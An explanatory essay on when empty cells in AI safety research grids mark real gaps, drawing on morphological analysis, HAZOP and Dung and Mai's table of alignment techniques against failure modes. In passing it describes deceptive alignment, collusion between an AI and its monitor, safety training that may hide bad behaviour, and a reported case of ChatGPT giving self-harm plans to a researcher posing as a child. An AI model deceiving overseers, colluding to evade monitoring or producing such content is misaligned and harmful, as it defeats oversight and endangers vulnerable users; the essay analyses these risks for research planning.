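# When empty cells in AI safety research grids mark real research gaps

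## What is a threat-model-by-method grid, and how does an empty cell become a gap?

A threat-model-by-method grid is a table of AI safety research, with ways AI could cause serious harm along one side and ways of reducing that harm along the other. AI safety researchers have never settled on a common list of problems, so people who want to know what the field is doing tend to map it, and this grid is a popular kind of map. The map-maker puts each published work in the cell or cells where it fits, then looks for empty cells. Surveys often present those cells as neglected research.

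A threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to harm. For example, a terrorist might get a chatbot's help in making a pathogen, or a system might deceive the people who supervise it. *Threat Model Literature Review* collects accounts of how a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could cause a catastrophe, and evaluates each by how well it helps researchers come up with projects and rank them.

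Failure modes are narrower. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines one as a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For instance, if a company uses one AI system to monitor another, collusion between the two is a failure mode.

The other side of the grid lists methods. A method is a technique or line of research for reducing a risk, such as unlearning, in which researchers try to remove chosen knowledge (of virology, say) from a model after training. Some grids instead use lifecycle stages, which are phases in building and using a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research topics roughly this way, into risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and the resilience of society when something goes wrong. Monitoring a chatbot already on the market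 would fall under control after deployment.

### Making a grid

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), for example, followed the whole procedure in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* to find out which of the risks AI poses to people under 18 have a matching protection.

The first step is to choose two axes. Saha and colleagues borrowed theirs from a taxonomy of risks that generative AI poses to young people and an MIT taxonomy of countermeasures. Borrowing is common because making a good list of risks is a large project. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses those subdomains to check which risks OpenAI's safety policy singles out for evaluation.

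The next choice is how finely to divide each axis. The youth taxonomy has six categories and 84 numbered risks, and the MIT taxonomy has four domains and 23 subcategories. For the same literature, crossing the broad headings would give a grid of 24 cells, and crossing the finest ones would give 1,932. Borrowed axes also fit imperfectly. Saha and colleagues had to add three risk categories, as well as six groups of countermeasures that had no place in the MIT taxonomy, including AI literacy lessons and features that help teenagers break away from a chatbot companion.

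Then the map-maker collects a corpus, the set of documents to sort. These can be papers or other texts, such as the laws and policies in a governance map from MIT. Saha and colleagues searched eight publication venues in human-computer interaction, responsible AI and security for papers that combined terms for young people, AI, and safety or risk. They got 750 records, removed 15 duplicates, screened the other 735 and kept 100, 71 of them from a single conference.

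Coding means assigning each item in the corpus to categories. For each paper, the first author noted the risks, the countermeasures, and whether each countermeasure had been proposed, designed or implemented, or evaluated. The coding rules determine what a filled cell means. For example, a paper got no credit for a countermeasure it mentioned only in its introduction.

The last step is to read off the empty cells. "The empty cells are equally informative," Saha and colleagues write, and they name four MIT subcategories, each an entire empty row, for which their corpus held no countermeasure: model security, model alignment, whistleblower protection and governance disclosure. They find the first two striking, and infer that the people who study children are not the people who shape the model. Along the other axis, they report just one risk without a proposed countermeasure, the reuse of children's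 data for purposes such as marketing, although their summary table shows five such risks out of 36. The paper has pages on choosing the axes, searching and coding, but only a few sentences on how a blank row becomes a finding.

### Counts and verdicts

All of this describes a count grid, in which each cell holds the studies, tools or organisations that the map-maker found for that pair. Researchers in other fields make evidence gap maps on the same principle. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, into a very small grid of four cells, according to whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. It finds a pronounced imbalance and treats the parts with few benchmarks as gaps in coverage. An empty cell in a count grid means that the map-maker looked for entries for that pair and found none.

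In a verdict grid, each cell records a judgment, usually whether a given method fails under a given condition. Dung and Mai's table, for example, compares seven methods with seven failure modes and marks every cell yes, no or unclear. A blank in such a table would mean only that its maker had not judged that pair, and would not show how much research exists. Somebody looking for neglected work in a verdict grid should look among the filled cells for entries marked "unclear" and for conditions under which nearly every method fails. The two kinds of grid look alike, so it is easy to read one as if it were the other.

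Filled cells in a count grid should also be interpreted carefully. Of the 80 links Saha and colleagues found between a countermeasure and a risk, 40 involved countermeasures that were just proposals, and only 14 involved ones that had reached evaluation.

### The demand for maps

One user asked for such a grid on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The user wanted to know whether anybody had systematically mapped the many new AI safety organisations to failure modes such as misalignment, misuse, deceptive alignment and gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence to AI systems), which are mostly threat models by the definitions above. The map would show which failure modes are well covered and where gaps remain, so that funders and researchers can set priorities. The user suggested starting from the AI Risk Repository and an existing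 list of organisations.

Others want much the same thing. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* was published in the hope that readers would use it to find "bottlenecks or missing pieces", which its maker had not tried to do. A reader commenting on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a long annotated list of research programmes, asked for a one-screen summary, perhaps a table with the field's standard problems as one axis.

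The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), comes with data that any reader can use to build a grid. Arb Research, the group behind it, gathered more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations, kept about 700, and arranged them by research agenda, a loose unit that can span many papers and several teams. For each agenda, the data include the number of papers, the estimated number of full-time workers, the funders, the general approach, the alignment problems the agenda might help with, and the "target case", meaning how bad a situation the work prepares for. The target case comes from a three-by-three grid in Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), where each cell holds one typical kind of research. Ngo calls the placing of any subfield in that grid "inherently subjective".

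Any two fields make a grid. Here is one that crosses the review's seven thematic sections with the target case and counts agendas:

| Section of the review | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | No case recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (a model's behaviour) | 16 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| White-box safety (a model's internals) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety by construction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
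| Make AI solve it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Multi-agent first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Evals (tests of models) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Excluding the column for missing entries, four of the 21 cells are empty. A hasty reader could report these as four neglected areas, including worst-case research on systems with many interacting AIs.

Which area looks neglected can also depend on whether the cells count papers or people. The review lists 18 papers for unlearning and six for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests while a model is running. But it estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning and more than 100 on safeguards.

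Arb Research admits that these data are rough. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and they assigned alignment problems to agendas by "best guess", assuming that each agenda succeeds. They also left out misuse, policy and security, so a reader who added a row for terrorism would find little to put in it, even if much research existed. One reader reported that three papers listed under a single agenda had invented titles, though the links were correct. That mistake would not affect a count of the papers, but anyone who sorted them by title would be relying on false information.

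A grid shows which methods are being applied to each problem, which a plain list does not. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), drawn from the same data, lists 13 problems with the number of agendas for each. The problem that a model may learn goals in training that misfire in new situations has the most, with 29, followed by the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors, with 26. One problem has none: any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. (The 2024 edition also left that problem blank, and explained that it lay largely outside the review's scope.) The list can therefore reveal a problem on which nobody seems to be working, but not whether the 26 agendas on fooling supervisors all rely on one family of methods and would fail together. A grid also forces its maker to consider pairs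 of problems and methods that nobody had thought to put together, which is most of its appeal. But crossing just 13 problems with seven sections produces 91 cells, none of which was chosen because it looked promising.

### From empty to gap

When a survey presents an empty cell as neglected research, it relies on an argument that usually stays unwritten. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The combination is possible: some conceivable piece of work would belong in the cell.
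2. No work filed in another cell already covers the problem.
3. The emptiness is more than chance and fine categories would produce.
4. The search and the coding would have found the work if it existed.
5. The work is worth doing.

Therefore the cell marks a research gap.

If the first premise is false, the cell represents an incoherent combination, and if the second is false, the problem is covered elsewhere. If both hold and a proper search still finds nothing, the cell is a confirmed absence, which counts as a research gap only if it is also worth filling. If the third premise is false, a cell can be truly empty, with no work overlooked or filed elsewhere, simply because there are more cells than studies. The work is missing, but its absence is not evidence that researchers have been avoiding the subject.

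The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. This figure is only an illustration, and the premises are not independent in practice, but it suggests why a glance at a grid is weak evidence of a gap.

Each premise can fail. The first fails in a grid of methods against lifecycle stages, which has a cell for unlearning at the planning stage, when there is no model yet. The second fails in Saha and colleagues' corpus. They coded privacy risks with an older taxonomy and found no distinct evidence for one of its categories, invasion. Yet they also report that one form of invasion, in which a system steers a child's choices, appeared throughout the papers under toxicity, misuse and wellbeing. The third fails at the same review's finest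 division, where 80 links spread over 1,932 cells would leave at least 1,852 empty, however well researchers had chosen their topics.

The fourth premise looks doubtful for the two empty cells in the multi-agent row of the table above. Five of the six agendas in that row have no recorded target case, so some of them may well belong in those cells. The premise is also open to question for Saha and colleagues' empty row on model alignment. The eight venues they covered did not include the big machine-learning conferences, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, so they would have missed a paper there on training models to treat children well.

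As for the fifth, one pair in their grid combines whistleblower protection with the risk that a speech recogniser misunderstands a child's accent. Someone could write a paper on that pair, but it is hard to think of anyone who would need it.

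## When is a combination impossible or meaningless?

The first of the five premises behind a research gap, that the combination is possible, is the easiest to check. It does not depend on what anyone has published, so the person building the grid can often settle it without searching the literature. Planners and engineers who combine lists into grids for other purposes routinely check for impossible combinations, and some of their rules also apply to AI safety.

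### Zwicky's box

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis and promoted it from the 1940s until he died in 1974. He used it to classify astronomical objects, to develop jet and rocket engines, and to think about the law of space travel. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2002) explains the method with a toy problem in which an object can have any of five colours, five textures and three sizes. Crossing the three lists gives a box of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 cells, each holding one combination, such as red, rough and large.

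The method later spread to futures studies, where analysts build scenarios by choosing one value for each of several uncertain factors. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, lists this as one of four main areas of use, along with engineering design, policy analysis and innovation. He also counts a two-way typology as a small morphological model, so a threat-by-method grid is one too.

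Crossing the lists produces every combination, including absurd ones that someone then has to remove. Ritchey, a methodologist who has directed more than 100 projects of this kind, calls this step cross-consistency assessment.

### 768 combinations and 144 questions

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, demonstrates this assessment with a model of how well Swedish rescue services had prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The model has five parameters, including planning level, training level and available equipment. Four parameters have four values each and one has three, which gives 768 combinations.

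To avoid discussing all 768 combinations one by one, the working group compares values two at a time. Five parameters make ten pairs. Six of those pairs join two four-value parameters and need 16 judgments each. The other four include the three-value parameter and need 12 each, so the total is 96 + 48 = 144 judgments. In general, the number of combinations is the product of the number of values in every parameter, while the number of judgments is found by multiplying the numbers of values in each pair of parameters and adding the results.

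A single rejected pair eliminates every combination that contains it. In the rescue model, a full preparedness plan cannot go with basic education only. The other three parameters can be set in 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 ways, so rejecting this pair removes 48 of the 768 combinations. After a group has checked all the pairs, usually only 1 to 10 percent of the combinations remain.

The work saved by checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Nine parameters with four values each make 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs. With two parameters, checking pairs saves nothing, because each pair is already a whole combination. The maker of a two-way grid must therefore judge the cells themselves, though a good reason will often rule out several cells in a row.

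With a third axis, checking pairs again takes less work than checking every cell. Crossing 13 alignment problems with seven groups of methods and, say, four lifecycle stages would give 364 cells, but only 91 + 52 + 28 = 171 pairs to check. However, pairwise checking misses combinations that fail only as a whole, as when a family can afford any two of a car, a boat and a long holiday, but not all three.

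For each pair of values, the group asks whether the two can coexist and enters one of three marks: a hyphen for a good fit, K for possible but poor or borderline, and X for impossible. Zwicky, who worked by hand, used only possible and impossible. The middle mark is useful on a research map because a far-fetched combination could still be the subject of a paper, and a map-maker with only two marks might cross it out.

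In Ritchey's matrix, if two parameters do not constrain each other directly, the group leaves the whole block of cells between them blank. The blank means that any value of one can go with any value of the other. Someone used to literature grids would take it to mean the opposite.

### Three grounds for an X

An X can rest on formal, empirical or normative grounds.

A formal X marks a contradiction between the terms themselves. For example, another of Ritchey's models, on the future of Sweden's bomb shelters, had one parameter for where to put shelters and another for the policy behind them. "Only largest cities" in the first contradicts "All get same shelter quality" in the second, whatever the facts about bombs or budgets.

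An empirical X is based on knowledge of the world, which for Ritchey includes the present state of technology and limits on resources as well as the laws of nature.

A normative X marks a combination that is possible but that someone judges undesirable. The fire chiefs in the rescue project pointed out that Sweden could supply specialised equipment to almost every rescue service, but that doing so without training would be bad policy. Some normative judgments are ethical, as when workshops for an Asian education ministry had to consider which purposes, if any, could justify assessing pupils' moral values.

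Ritchey allows only formal and empirical judgments at first, on the principle that analysts should find out what is possible before they decide what is desirable. The same order makes sense for a research map. A map-maker who crosses out a cell because the work seems pointless has skipped ahead to the fifth premise, and readers can't tell which crossed-out cells are impossible and which only seemed pointless.

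Ritchey also requires the group to record its reasons during the assessment, wherever they are not obvious, because people soon forget or confuse them. He says an analyst without good answers is "dead meat" when clients ask why the group thinks one pair is impossible, or whether it really believes that another is possible.

The marks are judgments, so different people will sometimes mark the same pair differently. Ritchey has run trials in which several groups assessed the same sets of parameters and then met to discuss where they differed. Two makers of an AI safety map could do the same in an afternoon. Many of their disagreements would probably be about labels. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually exposes some category that is too vague to judge. If two colleagues cannot agree on whether "model alignment" can go with a privacy risk, the label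 "model alignment" is probably too vague.

### What nobody can do yet

The example closest to an AI safety grid comes from a study of natural disasters done at an earthquake research centre in Kobe, Japan. Ritchey crossed types of hazard with strategies for reducing risk, which ranged from preventing the hazard, through limiting its consequences, to transferring the risk to somebody else. AI safety surveys use the same grid, with "threat" in place of "hazard" and "method" in place of "strategy".

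Three types of hazard got an X under both prevention and making the event itself less severe. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, for instance, although good building techniques and codes reduce the damage. Pairs just outside the crossed-out area got question marks, so that the group could discuss them and establish where the boundary lay.

A formally impossible cell stays empty for good, because no discovery will ever let Sweden build shelters only in its largest cities while giving everyone the same shelter quality. An empirically impossible cell could still be filled. Ritchey adds that earthquakes cannot "yet" be prevented, and preventing one contradicts no definition. If seismologists learned to release the strain in a fault gradually, the X would have to be removed. An empirically impossible cell can therefore describe a goal for researchers, and a map-maker who deletes it along with the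 formally impossible ones may delete the most ambitious goal on the map.

Research could remove only the empirical Xs that rest on present technology. For planning purposes, a combination that breaks a law of nature is as impossible as a contradiction. One that is merely too expensive may need a bigger budget rather than a new idea. Ritchey lets users add flags for such distinctions, including one for pairs that emerging technology might make possible and one for pairs that are possible but unrealistically expensive.

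Another flag marks pairs that need a decision from senior management. One of his examples is "Should more research be put into this area", which is what a funder wants to learn from a map. He treats this as a choice for the people in charge, separate from whether the pair is possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Dung and Mai point out that this should stop working for systems far more capable than the raters, because the raters could no longer tell whether an answer was true. A cell for RLHF on superhuman systems would therefore get an X, like the earthquake cell, with the limits of human judgment as the reason.

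Some researchers have tried to extend human feedback rather than give up on it. AI debate, for example, was meant to keep working on superhuman systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Dung and Mai doubt that debate would work at every level of ability, since gorillas could hardly judge a debate between humans. Still, the problem marked by the X was worth working on.

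### Could it exist, or does it exist?

Morphologists use cross-consistency assessment to judge whether a combination could exist. They expect many possible combinations to have no examples, and finding these is much of the method's appeal. A literature grid records only whether the map-maker found any work on a combination, so an empty cell looks the same whether nobody has tried the combination or nobody could.

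A paper in a cell proves that the combination is possible, so if the map-maker has marked that cell X, either the mark or the coding is wrong. An empty cell doesn't show whether the combination is possible. It is safer to mark the impossible cells before counting any papers, because a map-maker who has already seen a blank may conclude that the pair probably made no sense. Statisticians also treat cells that have to be empty, which they call structural zeros, separately from cells that merely happen to be empty.

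Marking too many Xs is also a problem. Ritchey warns that beginners look for incompatibilities everywhere and rule out legitimate options, and advises keeping an open mind about combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird", since some of them turn out to be new ideas. On a research map, a wrong X probably does more harm than a wrong blank, because it discourages people from investigating a combination they might otherwise have looked into.

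### How chemical engineers deal with nonsense

For half a century, engineers have looked for hazards in chemical plants using the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), whose grids are full of meaningless cells. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces the technique's origin to the design of a phenol plant at the British chemical company ICI in 1964.

A HAZOP team takes one section of a plant, such as a pipe, and lists the parameters that describe what it should do, such as flow, pressure and temperature. The team then pairs each parameter with a fixed set of guide words. The seven basic ones are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. Each pair suggests a deviation from the design. For example, *no* and *flow* make "no flow", and the team discusses what could stop the flow, what would happen next, and what protection is in place.

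The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) standard guide to the technique describes the pairs as a matrix that may have several empty spaces, because not every pair gives a credible deviation (IEC, 2001). The IEC replaced that edition in 2016 with *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, which revises the terminology.

Temperature is the standard example. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that "no temperature" is meaningless. *HAZOP*, a university textbook chapter (Borrelli, 2015), lists the common pairs in a table and gives temperature only two deviations, high and low.

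Crawley prints a whole matrix, drawn up with a client for the piping and oil circulation on a drilling rig. It crosses 15 parameters with seven guide words, for 105 cells. Thirty-nine cells have a number that refers to an item for discussion, one has a question mark, and 65 are blank. So more than 60 percent of a competent, finished grid is empty. A blank for reverse viscosity doesn't show that drilling engineers have neglected the topic, because the combination is meaningless.

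In the 1980s, Crawley recalls, many HAZOP teams applied every guide word to every parameter, even when the result was meaningless. Members got so used to this that they challenged any omission, however sensible. Preparing a matrix in advance let teams drop the trivial and impossible pairs and concentrate on real hazards. He thinks the matrix shows that its makers understand the process, and that for the same reason one plant's matrix probably won't suit another. People who build AI safety grids often borrow their axes, but they cannot safely borrow someone else's judgments about which combinations are meaningful.

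Some pairs seem meaningless until someone rewords them. Primatech gives the example of "as well as flow", which an engineer can reword as "what else might happen while a liquid is flowing?" One answer is a chemical reaction, which might block the pipe. An engineer who crossed out the pair at first sight would miss this hazard.

Crawley advises team leaders to ask about particular events, such as what would happen if a certain pump tripped, instead of reciting pairs. Similarly, a good test for a cell in a research grid is whether someone can describe, in one sentence, a study that would belong there. "Unlearning at the planning stage" sounds plausible as a pair of labels, but a researcher would have to remove, say, knowledge of virology from a model that does not yet exist.

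If every one-sentence description of a study that would fill the cell contradicts itself, the cell is formally impossible. If a description makes sense but nobody knows how to do the study, the obstacle is empirical, and whoever makes the grid should name it. If somebody could do the study now, the combination is possible, even if the result would be uninteresting.

### Impossible pairs in AI safety

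Some methods act on something the threat does not involve. Suppose a grid has a row for filters that a company runs on its servers to block dangerous requests to its chatbot, and a column for terrorists who download a model and run it on their own computers. The terrorists' requests never reach the company's servers, so the filters have nothing to block. A paper on training the downloadable model to refuse dangerous requests would be relevant to the threat, but it would belong in a different row.

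Timing can also make a pair impossible. Once a thief has copied a model, its developer can no longer use unlearning on the stolen copy. Similarly, IEC explains that a team cannot carry out a HAZOP while a system is still a concept, because the detailed design it would examine does not exist yet. Engineers have to use more basic methods at that stage.

It is easy to rule out too many combinations by overlooking that people can often address a failure long before it occurs. Emergent misalignment, for example, occurs when training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to misbehave in many unrelated areas. This cannot happen during data collection, because there is no model yet to misbehave. But engineers could screen the data for insecure code at that stage, and a study of such screening would belong in the cell for emergent misalignment and data collection.

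The map-maker therefore has to decide whether the stages on the axis mark when harm occurs or when somebody acts to prevent it. If they mark when somebody acts, very few pairs of a failure and a stage are impossible, because planners can prepare for almost anything.

In other cells, the axes overlap by definition, so the definitions alone show whether the combination is possible. For example, Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals in the world. Deceptive alignment is a failure in which a system pretends to share its makers' goals until they can no longer stop it. Dung and Mai reason that a system must be an agent to deceive people in this way. If they are right, a Scientist AI that matches its description cannot be deceptively aligned.

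Such a cell can still contain a research question. By definition, a true Scientist AI is not deceptive, but a team that sets out to build one may fail. Dung and Mai acknowledge that agency may emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in sufficiently capable systems. An X in this cell should come with a note that it applies to the system as its designers describe it, and that whether anyone can build such a system is still an open question.

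Overlap can also come from careless naming. If a grid lists "misuse safeguards" as a method and "accidents" as a threat, the cell where they meet will always be empty, because nobody would file work on accidents under misuse safeguards.

Ritchey doesn't mind overlapping lists and mocks the urge to remove them as "enslavement to orthogonality". In the shelter model, one list came from a study of economic and technical feasibility and the other from a government programme, so the contradictions between them usefully showed where the two sides disagreed. In a literature grid, the map-maker chooses both lists, so contradictions reveal no such disagreement and mostly add blank cells that someone may later mistake for gaps.

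### Credit for irrelevance

Dung and Mai's grid of verdicts on alignment techniques has no mark for a pair that does not apply.

Besides RLHF, debate and Scientist AI, the table covers four techniques. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system does the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a human breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, trains them on the combined result, and repeats the process with the resulting stronger AI.

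The conditions that might defeat them are the columns here. "Costly safety" means that developers are unwilling or unable to pay for it, and "hard checking" that checking a task is not much easier than doing it. Dung and Mai gave these verdicts:

| Technique | Costly safety | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Dangerous generalization |
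|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| RLAIF | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Weak-to-strong | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Debate | unclear | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Representation engineering | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Scientist AI | fail | unclear | pass | unclear | pass | pass | pass |
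| Iterated amplification | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Some passes have an odd basis. Dung and Mai write that collusion "is not relevant" to representation engineering and that task evaluation "is not a relevant concept" in iterated amplification, yet they count both pairs as passes in the table. RLHF passes on collusion because its training signals come directly from humans, so there is no second AI to collude with. Even that is debatable, because they also describe RLHF as using a reward model, trained on the human judgments, to steer the main model. In Ritchey's notation, K would be a safer mark than X.

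These passes are correct in a narrow sense, since representation engineering still works when other systems are colluding. But a pass can mean either that the technique counters the condition or that the two are unrelated. Debate has a pass for early deception because a successful debate can reveal that a system is deceptive. Representation engineering has a pass for collusion only because the two are unrelated. By that reasoning, a lock on the server-room door should also get a pass for collusion, hard checking and dangerous generalization.

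Sometimes a condition for a failure is absent because the method has removed it, and the method deserves credit for that. Emergent misalignment originates in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Iterated amplification, as Dung and Mai describe it, does not use pretraining. If they are right, emergent misalignment cannot occur, though this pass would no longer hold if a developer applied the method to a pretrained model. Representation engineering, by contrast, does nothing to stop other systems from colluding.

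The passes affect the paper's conclusions, because Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising for having the fewest failure modes. Each pair that does not apply gives a technique one fewer chance to fail, so a technique can rank well because few of the listed conditions apply to it.

In this case, the two pairs that they explicitly call irrelevant make little difference. Leaving them out would change the record of both iterated amplification and representation engineering from two failures in seven to two in six. (The two techniques tie either way, although the ranking singles out only iterated amplification.)

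A disagreement between the table and the text matters more. Dung and Mai write that systems trained through iterated amplification may be prone to deception, and to collusion among the AIs that work on different subtasks, but their table gives the technique a pass on both. The final version, published in July 2026, still contains this disagreement.

The cautious wording of that sentence does not explain the passes, because weak-to-strong generalization is marked as failing on collusion even though the text calls this only a "possible" failure mode. Dung and Mai also say in their discussion that early deception may defeat every technique except debate and Scientist AI, which again puts iterated amplification among the failures.

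Scientist AI also has a mismatch between text and table, though a smaller one. Extreme capability gains are a failure mode for it in the text but "unclear" in the table. Going by the text, Scientist AI has two failures and one open question, representation engineering has two failures, and iterated amplification has four. The case for Scientist AI mostly holds, but iterated amplification no longer ranks near the top.

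Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect others to revise it, so a few errors are forgivable. A fourth mark, for conditions that don't apply to a technique, would have prevented some of the problems. In Ritchey's procedure, when a value fits with nothing on another list, the group must add an option such as "Not relevant" to that list. A similar mark here would have made it easy to see how much of each technique's record came from conditions that did not apply to it.

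### Comparing patterns

Dung and Mai also use their grid in a better way, to look for techniques that fail under different conditions. Engineers in dangerous industries rely on several layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Ten independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion. If all ten fail under the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten, so nine of the layers add no protection.

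The rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are identical, so according to this table, adding one to the other protects against nothing new. RLHF differs from them only in its doubtful pass on collusion. This overlap is worrying because all three are relatively cheap and fit current ways of training models.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate can handle early deception, which representation engineering cannot, but it fails on capability gains, collusion, emergent misalignment and cases that are hard to check, all of which representation engineering can handle. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on fitting debate into standard training, with representation engineering as an additional layer.

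In this comparison, two methods can be irrelevant to each other, because the test is whether one layer still works when the other has failed. For example, if two debaters collude, representation engineering is unaffected. But it would still have to be good enough to keep the system safe alone, and the table can't show whether it is.

The column for costly safety fits the scheme less well. Adding a low-cost second layer does not reduce the cost of the first, so a pass there cannot make up for a fail. Neither technique copes with dangerous generalization from alignment training, so combining them does not protect against it. Six of the seven techniques fail under that condition, which Dung and Mai name as one of the most pressing research areas in AI safety.

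Anyone reusing these rows and columns for a literature grid would have to judge every pair again. Collusion is irrelevant to representation engineering if the question is whether collusion would defeat it, but a literature grid would show whether anyone has used representation engineering against collusion, which is a sensible question. For example, a researcher could look inside an AI monitor for signs that it was covering up for the system it was supposed to watch. RLHF and collusion also become a sensible pair, because human raters could mark down answers in which one system secretly coordinates with another.

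## When is an empty cell already covered by work filed elsewhere?

A cell can describe sensible research and still be empty because someone has already dealt with the problem under another heading. Map-makers file work by its stated topic, but much of it is also useful for other topics. Checking for this usually takes longer than checking for impossible combinations, because the map-maker has to know the research, and sometimes the law, well outside the cell.

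Work filed elsewhere can cover an empty cell by providing a general method, addressing a shared cause, or establishing a general law. The map-maker looks for each kind in a different place.

### General methods

Some methods address many threats at once. A company that stops thieves from copying its model also keeps it from terrorists, hostile governments and fraudsters, but a paper on how to do this may mention only "attackers". If whoever builds the grid files that paper under theft, the cells for terrorism and fraud in the same row stay blank. Checking the rest of the row can therefore show whether an empty cell is already covered.

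The "model-centric" approach to governing AI, described by the Knight First Amendment Institute, depends on this kind of coverage. Its supporters argue that action when a company trains and releases a model can reduce the risks from how people later use it. If they are right, one good safeguard at release could cover dozens of empty cells for particular uses.

### Shared causes

Several harms can have the same cause, so work on the cause may help with all of them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes many problems that start in training data, which may violate copyright or privacy, contain samples planted by an attacker, or teach a model false claims about vaccines. A reliable way to find bad samples before training would help with each of these. However, a map might file a paper on such a method under privacy alone, which would make the misinformation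 column look emptier than it is. Readers can find this work by looking at the earlier stage where the harm begins.

Two problems with the same cause may need different solutions. Reuel and colleagues point out that simple pattern matching can find social security numbers in a dataset, whereas recognising a copyright infringement takes legal knowledge and a judgment about how similar two texts are. So a privacy scanner may not catch copyright infringements, even though both problems start in the same data. A problem can also have more than one cause. Language models make up facts as well as repeating their training data, so a model trained on error-free data could still give bad advice about vaccines.

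### General laws

Courts have punished lawyers for submitting documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, mention two lawyers who had to pay $5,000 over six invented citations and a California firm that had to pay $31,000. Lawyers had a duty not to mislead courts long before chatbots existed, and it still applies when they use software.

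Someone who collected only documents about AI for the grid would miss this duty and might report that no rule deals with invented citations. Studying the grid more closely would not reveal the rule, because it is not in the documents they collected.

### The transfer test

All three kinds of coverage are easy to abuse. Somebody who dislikes a claimed gap can nearly always reply that alignment research, or the courts, will take care of it. A claim of coverage should have to pass a test of its own:

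1. Name the work that covers the cell. It should be a particular study, tool or law, since "alignment research" is too vague to check.
2. State what would have to transfer, meaning what must be true for that work to succeed on this problem as well.
3. Look for evidence that it does transfer, such as a trial on the threat in question or a case in which someone enforced the law.

In the earlier example of invented citations, developers can reduce the problem by having a model consult a database before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Popchanovska and colleagues note that its success depends heavily on how good, complete and current the database is. General work on this method would therefore cover legal citations only if the model had a complete and up-to-date collection of case law. A trial that gave the model real legal questions and counted the invented cases would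 be good evidence of coverage, and stronger evidence than a trial with medical questions.

If nobody has run such a trial, the cell is still uncovered, but the gap is smaller than it first appeared. Filling it may take only one trial of an existing method, which is much less work than inventing a new one.

Sometimes the evidence contradicts the claim that work filed elsewhere covers an empty cell. Saha and colleagues found no work on model alignment in their corpus on people under 18. One could argue that general safety training fills this row, because developers already train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a 13-year-old talks to the same model as everyone else. For that to be true, the model's caution would have to transfer to conversations with a child in distress.

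In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl and asked ChatGPT about self-harm. Popchanovska and colleagues report that it produced a detailed plan and farewell messages. They also cite studies arguing that RLHF, a standard part of general safety training, may hide bad behaviour rather than remove it. That would fit a model that seems safe in general but fails in a particular setting, though the test does not show whether this is what went wrong, how often ChatGPT fails, or which of its safeguards let the answer through. Still, the result is a good reason not to cross off the cell on the assumption that general safety training covers it.

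### 609 cells of AI rules

General laws matter most on maps of governance, which are often built from documents with "AI" in the title. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Covi Franklin (2026) examined how well existing rules cover the major risks. Franklin chose 21 governance instruments for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most advanced AI. They include the European Union's AI Act, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international declaration from a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic. Crossing the 21 instruments with 29 subcategories of risk gave 609 cells.

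A cell scores 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk, 1 if it only mentions the risk, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties or something similar back them up. Franklin scored what each instrument mandates and gave no credit for what it might imply.

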